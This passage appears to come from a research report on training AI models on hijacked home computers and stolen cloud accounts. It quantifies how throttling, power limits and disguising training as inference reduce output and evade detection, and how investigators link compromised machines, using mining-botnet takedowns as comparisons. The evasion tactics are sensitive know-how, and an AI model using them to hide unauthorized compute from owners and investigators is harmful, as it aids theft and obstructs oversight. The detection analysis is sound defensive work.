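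The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because the provider would be using the same data for a new purpose. A customer who accepts that a provider counts machine hours to calculate a bill hasn't agreed to let it work out what the machines are doing, much less tell the government.

For stolen accounts, however, the provider could avoid most of the objection by making classification optional and sending the results only to the customer. A company that wants to detect secret training on its account has good reason to agree, and one with workloads it considers too sensitive can decline. The provider would still have to contact the customer through a channel outside the account, because the TRIPLESTRENGTH attackers had made themselves billing contacts and would have received the warning too.

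## How much training is lost by throttling

An intruder can weaken most of the signs described so far by throttling the job, which means running it below the hardware's full speed or only part of the time. The intruder can run the job for fewer hours, limit its power draw, limit its VRAM use, or alter its steps to resemble other work. All four reduce the amount of training done, but by different amounts, and the same restriction often reduces a cryptocurrency miner's output less.

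### Fewer hours

A miner that runs for eight hours a day earns about a third of what it would earn around the clock. Each hash is independent of the others, so only the number of hours matters.

Training on a single card also falls to about a third, and each stop and start loses a little more time. Loading a 12 GB checkpoint takes 24 seconds from a disk that reads 500 MB a second, which hardly matters once a night. The loss is larger if the owner comes home early and training stops unexpectedly. A program that saves its progress once an hour then loses half an hour of work on average, or 6% of an eight-hour night.

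The loss grows when the free time comes in short pieces. Suppose the eight hours consist of ten stretches of 48 minutes. A program that saves once an hour would never save and would restart from the same point every time. Saving every ten minutes would preserve 40 of every 48 minutes, but the program would write 40 checkpoints a day, or 480 GB, which gives security software much more to find. A run that trains only a small set of added parameters mostly avoids this problem, because its checkpoints are about a hundredth of the size.

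### Lower power

A power limit caps the number of watts a card may draw. When the card reaches the limit, it lowers the clock speed of its processor cores. This reduces power by a larger percentage than speed, because a slower clock also allows a lower voltage, and the power used for switching grows with the square of the voltage. If voltage and clock speed both fell by 10%, switching power would fall by 27%.

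*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a university computing centre in Erlangen, Germany, measured the effect of lower power limits on two data-centre cards that normally run at up to 700 watts. The table shows how much of its full speed each training job kept. A 400-watt limit is 57% of the normal limit, and a 200-watt limit is 29%.

| Training job | H100 at 400 W | H200 at 400 W | H100 at 200 W | H200 at 200 W |
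|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 82% | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | 96% | 75% | 57% | 30% |
| Image classifier (ViT-L/16) | 85% | 72% | 38% | 24% |
| Image generator (Stable Diffusion v2) | 91% | 74% | 47% | 27% |

With a 400-watt limit, every job lost a smaller share of its speed than of its power. With a 200-watt limit, the H200 no longer had this advantage, and three of its four jobs ran at slightly less than 29% of their full speed. Memory and other circuits need power however slowly the cores run, so a very low limit leaves little for the cores.

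The H200 loses more than the H100 at the same power limit because its faster memory uses a larger share of the power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found this in a simpler test where the cards only multiplied large tables of numbers. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 watts made both cards much faster, but between 500 and 700 watts, each additional 100 watts increased speed by only about 10%.

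Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, tested a wider range of language-model training. They ran 25 jobs on groups of 8 to 32 H200s, with limits from 200 to 700 watts, in 131 runs of half an hour each. For every limit they computed

ratio = (1 − P/P_max) / (1 − T/T_max),

where P is the power drawn, T is the throughput in tokens per second, and P_max and T_max are the values without a reduced limit. They then averaged the ratio over the limits tested. A ratio of 1 means that speed falls in step with power, and a higher ratio means that it falls less.

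The ratio ranged from 1.10 to 2.67 across the 25 jobs. The median was 1.27 for models that use all their parameters for every token, so cutting power by 30% would slow training by about 24%. For fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, the median was 2.10, and the same cut would slow training by about 14%. The difference arises because a power limit slows the H200's cores but leaves its memory clock almost unchanged, so jobs that spend much of their time waiting for memory lose less speed.

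The researchers work for Emerald AI, a company that promotes data centres able to reduce their power use on request, so the result suits their employer, but the Erlangen measurements support it. For the 8-billion-parameter language model on the H200, lowering the power limit by 43% reduced speed by 35%. The ratio of power saved to speed lost is therefore about 1.24, if the card used all the power it was allowed.

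For the same reason, mining a coin whose hashes consist mostly of memory reads would probably slow down even less than training does under a moderate power limit. Mining output should be roughly proportional to the hours run and the number of machines, but not to the watts drawn.

A search in late 2026 found no such curve for training on a home card, and other cards may behave differently. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested inference on cards from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. A language model working on a single request drew about 420 watts per card. Limiting the power to 400 watts did not slow the model, but limiting it to 300 watts made it 3.1 times slower and raised the energy used per token to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. If training on a home card slowed as sharply, an intruder who set the limit too low would lose most of the training speed.

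### Less VRAM

A job that leaves half the memory of an 8 GB card free for the owner has 4 GB to use. At 16 bytes per parameter, it can train a model of at most 0.25 billion parameters, before counting activations. Running the job for longer doesn't overcome this limit on model size, though it can make up for the other losses from throttling. A Ravencoin miner also has a memory limit, since it can't run without nearly 6 GB for its table, but restricting its memory above that amount doesn't slow it down.

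If the model still fits, the program has less room for activations and must use smaller batches. An optimizer update takes the same time at any batch size, about 60 milliseconds on a home card for the one-billion-parameter model discussed earlier. The table assumes that a step with 4,000 tokens takes 0.8 seconds, including the update, and that the rest of the step time is proportional to batch size.

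| Tokens per batch | Time per step | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 s | 5,000 tokens a second |
| 1,000 | 0.25 s | 4,080 |
| 500 | 0.15 s | 3,280 |

The real loss could be larger, because a small batch may leave some of the card's cores idle. Programs commonly add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, which avoids most of the loss in the table but still leaves those cores idle.

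Two other ways of saving memory also slow training. Recomputing activations instead of storing them cuts the card to roughly 75% of its speed. Moving the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory can slow training more. An update that moves 28 GB would take almost 0.9 seconds over a 32 GB-a-second link, instead of 60 milliseconds in VRAM. The 0.8-second step would then take 1.6 seconds, which halves the throughput.

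*Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) reports that many home graphics cards have 6 to 12 GB of memory, which makes it hard to train on long texts or in large batches. It also notes that few researchers have studied how efficiently such cards fine-tune models. Processor speed is less of a problem. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a small language model on a cluster of RTX 5090 gaming cards, which have 32 GB of memory each. The cards reached about 73% of their rated arithmetic speed, by a measure that weights the different number formats used. But they ran at full power in one cluster, with a model chosen to suit them, and a hijacked computer is unlikely to offer any of these advantages.

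### Altered execution

The most expensive restriction is usually to change the job itself so that its measurements resemble those of another workload. Gargiulo and Kulp, who disguised training as inference, define the penalty as

penalty = 100% × (1 − disguised throughput / normal throughput),

where throughput counts only tokens that the model trains on, and normal throughput is that of ordinary training of all the parameters of the same model. Any inference that a disguise adds therefore counts as lost time. They give penalties for four of their 17 models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters.

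| Disguise | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 28.1–55.8% |
| Throttling | 39.1–41.7% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48.1–56.2% |
| Mixing inference with training of added parameters only | 33.8–69.3% |

The last row probably understates the loss. It compares the disguised run with training all parameters, which is normally much slower than training only added ones. An intruder who had planned to train only added parameters anyway would lose more than the table shows.

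All the figures come from a single H200, and the penalty measures speed, not the quality of the resulting model. A disguise can slow learning even if the card processes as many tokens as before. For example, Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide the rhythm that training creates in a data centre's power use. Their most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which did not reduce throughput, but the model learned less from each token.

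The reason is that larger batches have diminishing returns. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, an optimizer update based on a batch of size B makes

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that it would make with unlimited data. B_noise measures how much the gradients differ from one piece of text to the next. While a batch is much smaller than B_noise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress. Once it is much larger, the extra text adds little.

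In the experiment, B_noise was about 14 small batches, and ordinary training used 8 for each update. Progress per token is proportional to 1/(B + B_noise), where B is the number of small batches in the update. This is 1/22 for an update with 8 small batches and 1/78 for one with 64, so each token in the larger update contributes 28% as much as a token in the smaller one. A disguise that makes some updates very large wastes much of the text in them, and the very small updates don't make up for the loss.

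Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. Two versions of the disguise needed 93% and 267% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss. The first version still needed 81% more after the researchers tuned the optimizer separately for it and for ordinary training. The formula correctly predicted that the second version would need more computation, but it underestimated the increase at 163%.

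The model in this experiment was tiny, and nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to one with billions of parameters. The evidence that the disguise works also comes from simulated power readings. A single graphics card in a home computer has no strong rhythm in its power use to hide, so an intruder there would have no reason to accept the lost training.

The two studies report lost training differently, and their percentages are easy to misread. Training that needs 93% more computation to reach the same point loses 48% of its progress, not 93%. The next table puts the results on one scale.

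| Measured cost | Normal progress that remains |
|---|---|
| 28.1% less throughput | 72% |
| 69.3% less throughput | 31% |
| 93% more computation for the same loss | 52% |
| 267% more computation for the same loss | 27% |

### Why shared training can lose more than mining

If one of ten mining computers runs at half speed, the group produces 95% of its normal output. If ten computers train one model and exchange gradients after every step, the whole group runs at half speed, because each step has to wait for the slowest computer. Even in professional data centres, slow components can cut the speed of a run by tens of percent, according to research that Kimpson and colleagues cite. Home computers that throttle themselves whenever their owners are active would vary in speed much more.

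Limited hours make the waiting worse. If two computers each run for a random third of the day, both are running for a ninth of it on average. Ten such computers would all run together for less than two seconds a day. They overlap more if they all run at night in the same time zone, and a system like Learning@home can carry on when some participants are missing. But with random hours, training that always needs every computer would make almost no progress, while cryptocurrency mining on the same computers would still earn a third of its usual income.

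Low-communication training reduces the waiting, but each exchange takes a fixed amount of time. In the earlier example, a computer needed 200 seconds to upload 0.5 GB of parameter changes after 500 steps. If throttling has let it finish only 100 steps since the last exchange, the upload still takes 200 seconds, so the communication time per step is five times as high. If the group instead waits until every computer has finished 500 steps, the fast ones sit idle.

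The group can also stop waiting and accept changes whenever they arrive. A late change is stale, meaning the computer calculated it from an older version of the model. Some of it may repeat other computers' contributions or push the model in a direction that no longer helps. The group can give stale changes less weight or discard them, but either way it loses some of the work. Nobody appears to have measured this loss for throttled home computers. It could be large, since a computer that is off for 16 hours misses 11 or 12 exchanges if they happen every 83 minutes.

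After an interruption, a computer that has missed several exchanges must also download the current model before it can continue training. For a model with one billion parameters, that is 2 GB each night, or 60 GB over 30 nights. If the computer shuts down at a random moment in the 83-minute cycle, it also loses about 42 minutes of training on average, or 9% of an eight-hour night, unless it has saved a checkpoint. A computer that loses its progress every hour would never complete an exchange, while a miner on the same computer would earn nearly its full income.

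However, throttling a very large group can slow training less than the number of lost cards suggests, because large batches have diminishing returns. Suppose that B_noise equals the combined batch of 1,000 cards. By the formula above, an update from 10,000 cards would make 91% of the greatest possible progress, and one from 2,000 cards would make 67%. Losing four-fifths of the cards would therefore reduce the progress per update by only about a quarter. The real value of B_noise depends on the model, the text and the stage of training.

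### An example with 10,000 cards

Suppose an intruder controls 10,000 home computers with identical graphics cards and runs each for eight hours a day, with a disguise and with power limited to 57% of normal. The table multiplies the losses together and gives what is left as the equivalent number of cards running at full speed around the clock. Because there is no measured curve for home cards, the two columns use the figures for training the 8-billion-parameter language model, 82% on the H100 and 65% on the H200.

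| Restriction, added to those above it | Full-time cards left, H100 figure | Full-time cards left, H200 figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Eight hours a day | 3,330 | 3,330 |
| Power limit | 2,740 | 2,180 |
| Disguise with the smallest penalty (28.1%) | 1,970 | 1,570 |
| Disguise with the largest penalty (69.3%), instead of the smallest | 840 | 670 |

The intruder keeps 8 to 20% of the computing power with the H100 figure and 7 to 16% with the H200 figure, before any losses from communication, waiting or stale changes. The short working day causes the largest single loss in the example unless the disguise is one of those that use up the most computing power.

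Multiplying the percentages is only an approximation, because the losses aren't independent:

- The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested include throttling. A card that already pauses or works more slowly may rarely reach its power limit, so the multiplication would count some of the same loss twice.
- A disguise changes how much of the time the card waits for memory, which in turn changes how much speed the power limit costs.
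- Eight hours on the clock give less than eight hours of training if the owner interrupts the job.
- The power and disguise figures come from data-centre cards, and nobody has measured the two restrictions together.

Throttling still leaves a large amount of computing power. If each home card sustains 30 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 840 full-time cards do as much arithmetic as 25 of the eight-A100 machines that Sysdig's intruder rented, and 1,970 cards do as much as 59. Renting those machines would cost roughly $20,000 to $46,000 a day. But each home card's small VRAM and slow connection would still limit the group's ability to train a large model.

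### Whether slowing down hides a job

Slowing a job down doesn't reliably hide it from a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari tested several kinds of slowed training against classifiers that had not been trained on examples of that kind. Detection ranged from 59.1% to 98.2%, and the lowest result was well below the others. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, after being trained on other disguises, detected every throttled run, although throttling had reduced the amount of training done by about 40%.

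Slowing training down more doesn't always hide it better. Kimpson and colleagues added idle time to hide the rhythm of training in their simulated data centre. The most successful version increased the time per token by 159%, leaving 39% of the normal speed, and hid only 24% of the five-minute periods. Another version increased the time by 375% and hid just 12%. Classifiers and trackers detect patterns over time, and a slower job can have as clear a pattern as a fast one.

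Throttling is more effective at hiding training from people. In the earlier example of a desktop training around the clock, limiting the card to 57% of its 300 watts and to eight hours a night would cut the extra electricity from 230 to 47 kWh a month, and its cost from $42 to about $8.50. The extra electricity falls to 20% of the original amount, while the training falls to 22 or 27%, depending on which power figure applies. The fans are also quieter, and games run normally if the job stops whenever the owner is playing.

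The ESEA miner allegedly ran only while players were away, which reduced its income but helped keep it hidden. Limiting a training job in the same way slows it down, so somebody may find the program before the model is finished.

A slower job also has to stay hidden for longer. Training the one-billion-parameter model from scratch takes 46 days on a home card at full speed, and 168 days at 27% of that. If the owner has a 1% chance of discovering the full-speed job on any given day, the chance of discovery before it finishes is 37%. If throttling halves the daily chance to 0.5%, the total chance rises to 57%, because the job runs for 122 more days. Throttling would have to cut the daily chance by nearly three-quarters to keep the total at 37%. An intruder could throttle a short job with little added exposure. Adapting the same model, for example, takes half an hour at full speed and under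 two hours at 27%.

A power limit can also reveal unauthorized training. Colangelo and colleagues checked their limits by reading them back from the cards, and security software could do the same on a home computer. If the limit changed while nobody was using the computer, the owner would have reason to investigate. Clock speeds provide a second check, because a power-limited H200 runs its cores slowly but its memory at normal speed. Some owners lower the limit themselves to keep the fans quiet, so the software would need a record of the card's earlier settings.

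In a stolen cloud account, running a machine at reduced speed makes the job easier to notice. The provider charges for every hour the machine is on, however little work it does. The 33-hour run on eight A100s described earlier cost about $1,100. At half speed it would take 67 hours and cost about $2,200, giving a delayed cost alert another day and a half to arrive. The intruder could instead shut the machine down between short sessions, but each new session adds another launch to the provider's records.

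## How one discovery exposes the other machines

Throttling makes each hijacked computer harder to notice, but the operator then needs more computers to do the same amount of training. A report about any one of them can lead investigators to the others.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose an operator trains on N machines, and each has a chance p of producing a report on any given day. A report here means that an owner or a security program alerts somebody who could investigate. If the machines are independent, the chance that none of them produces a report is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one report is therefore

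1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a hijacked machine has a 0.1% chance of being reported each day, it would run for an average of 1,000 days before anyone reported it. A group of 1,000 such machines has a 63% chance of at least one report on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

For a fixed amount of training, using fewer machines doesn't reduce the expected number of reports. If a run needs 30,000 machine-days, the expected number of reports at this rate is 30, whether the run uses 1,000 machines for 30 days or 10,000 machines for three. But investigators have less time to act before the run ends if it uses more machines.

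### When throttling reduces the number of reports

If throttling cuts each machine to a fraction f of its normal output, the operator needs N/f machines for the same total. Throttling lowers the expected number of reports only if p falls by more than a factor of 1/f. At f = 20%, the operator needs 5,000 machines instead of 1,000, so p has to fall from 0.1% to below 0.02%.

| Machines | Daily chance per machine | Expected reports a day | Chance of at least one report a day |
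|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at full speed | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 throttled | 0.1% | 5 | 99% |
| 5,000 throttled | 0.05% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 5,000 throttled | 0.02% | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 throttled | 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% |

Whether throttling reaches this break-even point depends on what causes the reports. An owner who no longer hears the fans may never complain, so reports from people could fall steeply. But throttling doesn't remove other evidence, such as signs of the break-in, files on the disk and contact with outside computers. If this evidence accounts for more than a fifth of the original 0.1%, p will stay above 0.02% however quietly the card runs. Nobody appears to have measured p for hijacked training machines, so these values are only illustrations.

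### What one captured machine reveals

A captured machine may contain the operator's scripts and settings, the addresses it downloaded the model and training text from, and the addresses of the server or other computers it synchronizes with. Investigators can search for the same files and addresses elsewhere.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, could also link machines to each other. In the simplest form of low-communication training, all machines start each round from the same parameters, so two computers that saved those parameters in the same round would have identical copies. This would be strong evidence that both belong to one run. If the run adapts a public model, only the changed or added parameters count as evidence, because many unrelated people have the original. Investigators could also run the checkpoint to find out what the model does. No published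 investigation appears to have used checkpoints in this way.

Investigators have traced mining operations from a single program. Gen Digital's *Putting an end to Retadup* (2019) describes how researchers at Avast, an antivirus company, became interested in a Monero miner that was unusually good at hiding inside another program, and found that a worm called Retadup was installing it. The worm contained the addresses of its control servers, most of which were in France, so Avast contacted the French Gendarmerie.

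The Gendarmerie obtained a copy of a server's disk from the hosting company. The control software kept a database of victims, including each computer's IP address and country. The server also ran a mining proxy, a program that combines the work of many miners so that they appear to the pool as only a few. Saved settings listed the pools that the operators had used or tried.

The Gendarmerie then replaced the control server with one that made the worm delete itself. TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers* reports that several thousand infected computers connected in the first second, and more than 850,000 between 2 July and 19 August 2019. Police had arrested nobody when TechSpot published the article. The operation depended on a flaw in the worm's design as well as on the server, so investigators can't count on repeating it.

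Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, linked mining programs on a much larger scale. They started with 4.5 million malware samples, of which about 1.2 million were miners or supporting programs. They connected samples that had something in common, such as a payout wallet, proxy, download address or installer. They counted each connected group as one campaign and found more than 11,000.

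Researchers grouping mining malware into campaigns did not connect samples merely because both used XMRig, since unrelated criminals use it too. An investigator looking for unauthorized training would have to treat PyTorch the same way. Even with this precaution, the method can merge separate operators who rent the same little-known service, so a campaign isn't necessarily the work of one group.

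### Wallets and pools

Many pools publish how much they have paid each wallet address, so an address found on one infected computer can reveal the income of an entire operation. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced about 163,000 Monero, worth roughly $20 million, to seven wallets in a campaign they called Freebuf.

In September 2018, researchers reported the Freebuf campaign's wallets to the largest mining pools, which banned two of them in October. One pool told the researchers that machines using these two wallets had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses. The operator moved to another pool. Payments fell considerably, but Monero also changed its mining algorithm in October, so the bans may not explain the whole drop. A second campaign, which had more than 13,000 IP addresses behind one wallet, also moved after a ban and continued to earn money.

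The operators of Smominru, another Monero botnet (a network of infected computers under common control), recovered in a similar way. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports that researchers counted more than 526,000 infected Windows computers by sinkholing, or redirecting them to a server that investigators control. The mining pool banned the operators' wallet several days after the operation began. The operators then registered new domains, switched to a new wallet at the same pool and regained two-thirds of their earlier mining speed.

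In *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, Dahan (2025), a researcher at the security company Akamai, attacked the proxy instead of the wallet. Pools protect their servers by temporarily banning miners that submit invalid results. Posing as another victim, Dahan connected to a criminal proxy and submitted invalid results until the pool banned it. The proxy's output fell from 3.3 million hashes a second to zero, and the whole campaign's estimated annual revenue fell from almost $50,000 to $12,000. A second campaign had no proxy, so he got its wallet banned instead, but its mining recovered once he stopped.

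Monero's developers also have some control over illicit mining. They changed the mining algorithm three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and miners that weren't updated stopped earning. Only about 28% of the campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied were still active after the first change, and 3.5% after the third. Some of the campaigns that stopped would have ended anyway. An outdated miner also keeps using the victim's electricity.

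Hijacked training doesn't need anyone outside the operation to accept its results or pay for them, so investigators have no mining pool to contact and no public record of earnings from which to estimate the operation's size. They would have to target the servers that coordinate the run or store its files, which requires cooperation from the hosting companies. Proofpoint notified the company hosting Smominru's control servers and got no reply.

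### Finding the rest of a peer-to-peer network

Some botnets can operate without a central server. Each infected computer keeps a list of others, called peers, and passes commands to them. A training group could work similarly. Storm, a botnet from 2007, used a version of Kademlia, the lookup system that Learning@home also uses.

*SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of mapping such networks. One is a crawler, which starts with the peer addresses in one captured program, asks each peer for its own list, and repeats this with every new address. But home routers usually block connections from outside. Between 60 and 87% of the machines the crawlers found were behind routers, firewalls or proxies, so the crawlers couldn't check whether they were infected.

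The second method uses a sensor, a computer that joins the network as a fake peer and waits for others to contact it. Infected home computers can reach it because their routers allow outgoing connections. The researchers introduced their sensors three weeks before the test so that the sensors' addresses had time to spread through the peer lists. They then compared both methods over 24 hours in November 2012.

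| Botnet | IP addresses found by crawler | IP addresses that contacted sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 40.8 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2, largest network | 350,436 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

The difference was largest for Sality because its peers rarely pass on the addresses of computers that can't accept incoming connections. The counts only approximate the number of machines, because a home computer's address can change during the day and several computers can share one address.

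Both methods require detailed knowledge of how the network communicates, which *Reconstruction of C&C Channel for P2P Botnet* (2019) notes takes a long time to acquire. *Review of Advanced Monitoring Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Botnets* (2022) adds that some botnets defend against monitoring and that their operators can sometimes trace investigators. A training group that admitted only machines with a secret key would be harder to join, although investigators might find the key on a captured computer.

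The ZeroAccess botnet, which mined Bitcoin and faked clicks on advertisements, shows how much of a network such an investigation can reach. SecurityWeek reports that it controlled 1.9 million computers on a typical day. Symantec found weaknesses in how these computers communicated, but the operators had begun distributing a corrected version. Symantec therefore began sinkholing early, on 16 July 2013, and detached more than half a million computers, according to SiliconANGLE. In tests, capturing a newly infected computer took an average of five minutes. Most of the network remained outside Symantec's control.

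### Reports that lead nowhere

The formula for N machines assumes that reports are independent, which they often aren't. An antivirus update can flag the same file on every computer at once, and the ESEA players compared symptoms on a shared forum. In the extreme case, only a single update can expose the 1,000 machines. It has a 0.1% chance of arriving on any given day, and it exposes all of them at once. The expected number of reports is still one a day, but the chance of getting any report on a given day is 0.1% instead of 63%.

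Many reports also never reach an investigator. If someone follows up only 1% of them, the 1,000 machines have a 1% chance a day of triggering an investigation, or 26% over 30 days. The 1% is an assumption, but the problem did occur with Retadup. Victims sent Avast hundreds of complaints that its antivirus program was flagging harmless files, but the files belonged to the worm. The five most popular videos on removing Retadup had more than 250,000 views combined, so many victims probably noticed something wrong and tried to clean their own computers.

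Even security companies can be slow to follow up. Trend Micro published technical articles about the Retadup worm in 2017 and 2018. Avast, another security company, could detect the worm before March 2019 but began monitoring it closely only that month. The disinfection began about three months after Avast contacted the Gendarmerie at the end of March.

A takedown delayed by three months hurts a training operation much less than a mining one. A takedown ends a miner's future income, so it is worthwhile even after years. After three months, a 30-day training run would already be finished, and the operator would have the model. If investigators moved faster and removed a third of the machines, the operator could continue on the rest from the latest checkpoint.

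### How well scattered machines can be connected

Smominru shows how hard it can be to recognize that separate findings belong to one operation. According to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article, most earlier reports had covered only a fraction of the group's activity. One security company called the botnet MyKings and another called it Smominru. SecurityWeek notes that both sets of findings also fit a third company's report on a group it called the Hex Men. These investigators could compare wallets and mining-pool statistics. Investigators of unauthorized training would have neither, and the hijacked computers might be in different countries and use different internet providers.

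Machines training one model together can't go long without communicating. Rossow and colleagues make the same point about peer-to-peer botnets, which stop working if their peers don't communicate. Computers in the Zeus botnet contacted their neighbours every 30 minutes, and those in Sality every 40. At the 83-minute interval in the earlier shared-training example, a few hours of traffic from one captured machine would reveal where it sends its parameter changes. An operator could put a relay between the machines, as miners do with a proxy, but then many victims would connect to the same address.

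Network operators can also look for these connections without capturing a machine first. *PeerHunter* (2017) describes a system that groups computers by their shared contacts, because bots in one network tend to communicate with the same peers. The system needs traffic records from several infected computers, which a large company or internet provider might have but a household would not.

This reply is convincing for a long shared run, but it doesn't apply to jobs that fit on one computer, such as the half-hour adaptation described earlier. If 1,000 hijacked computers each ran a separate job like that, investigators could link them only through the break-in, the files, and the addresses used at the beginning and end of each job.
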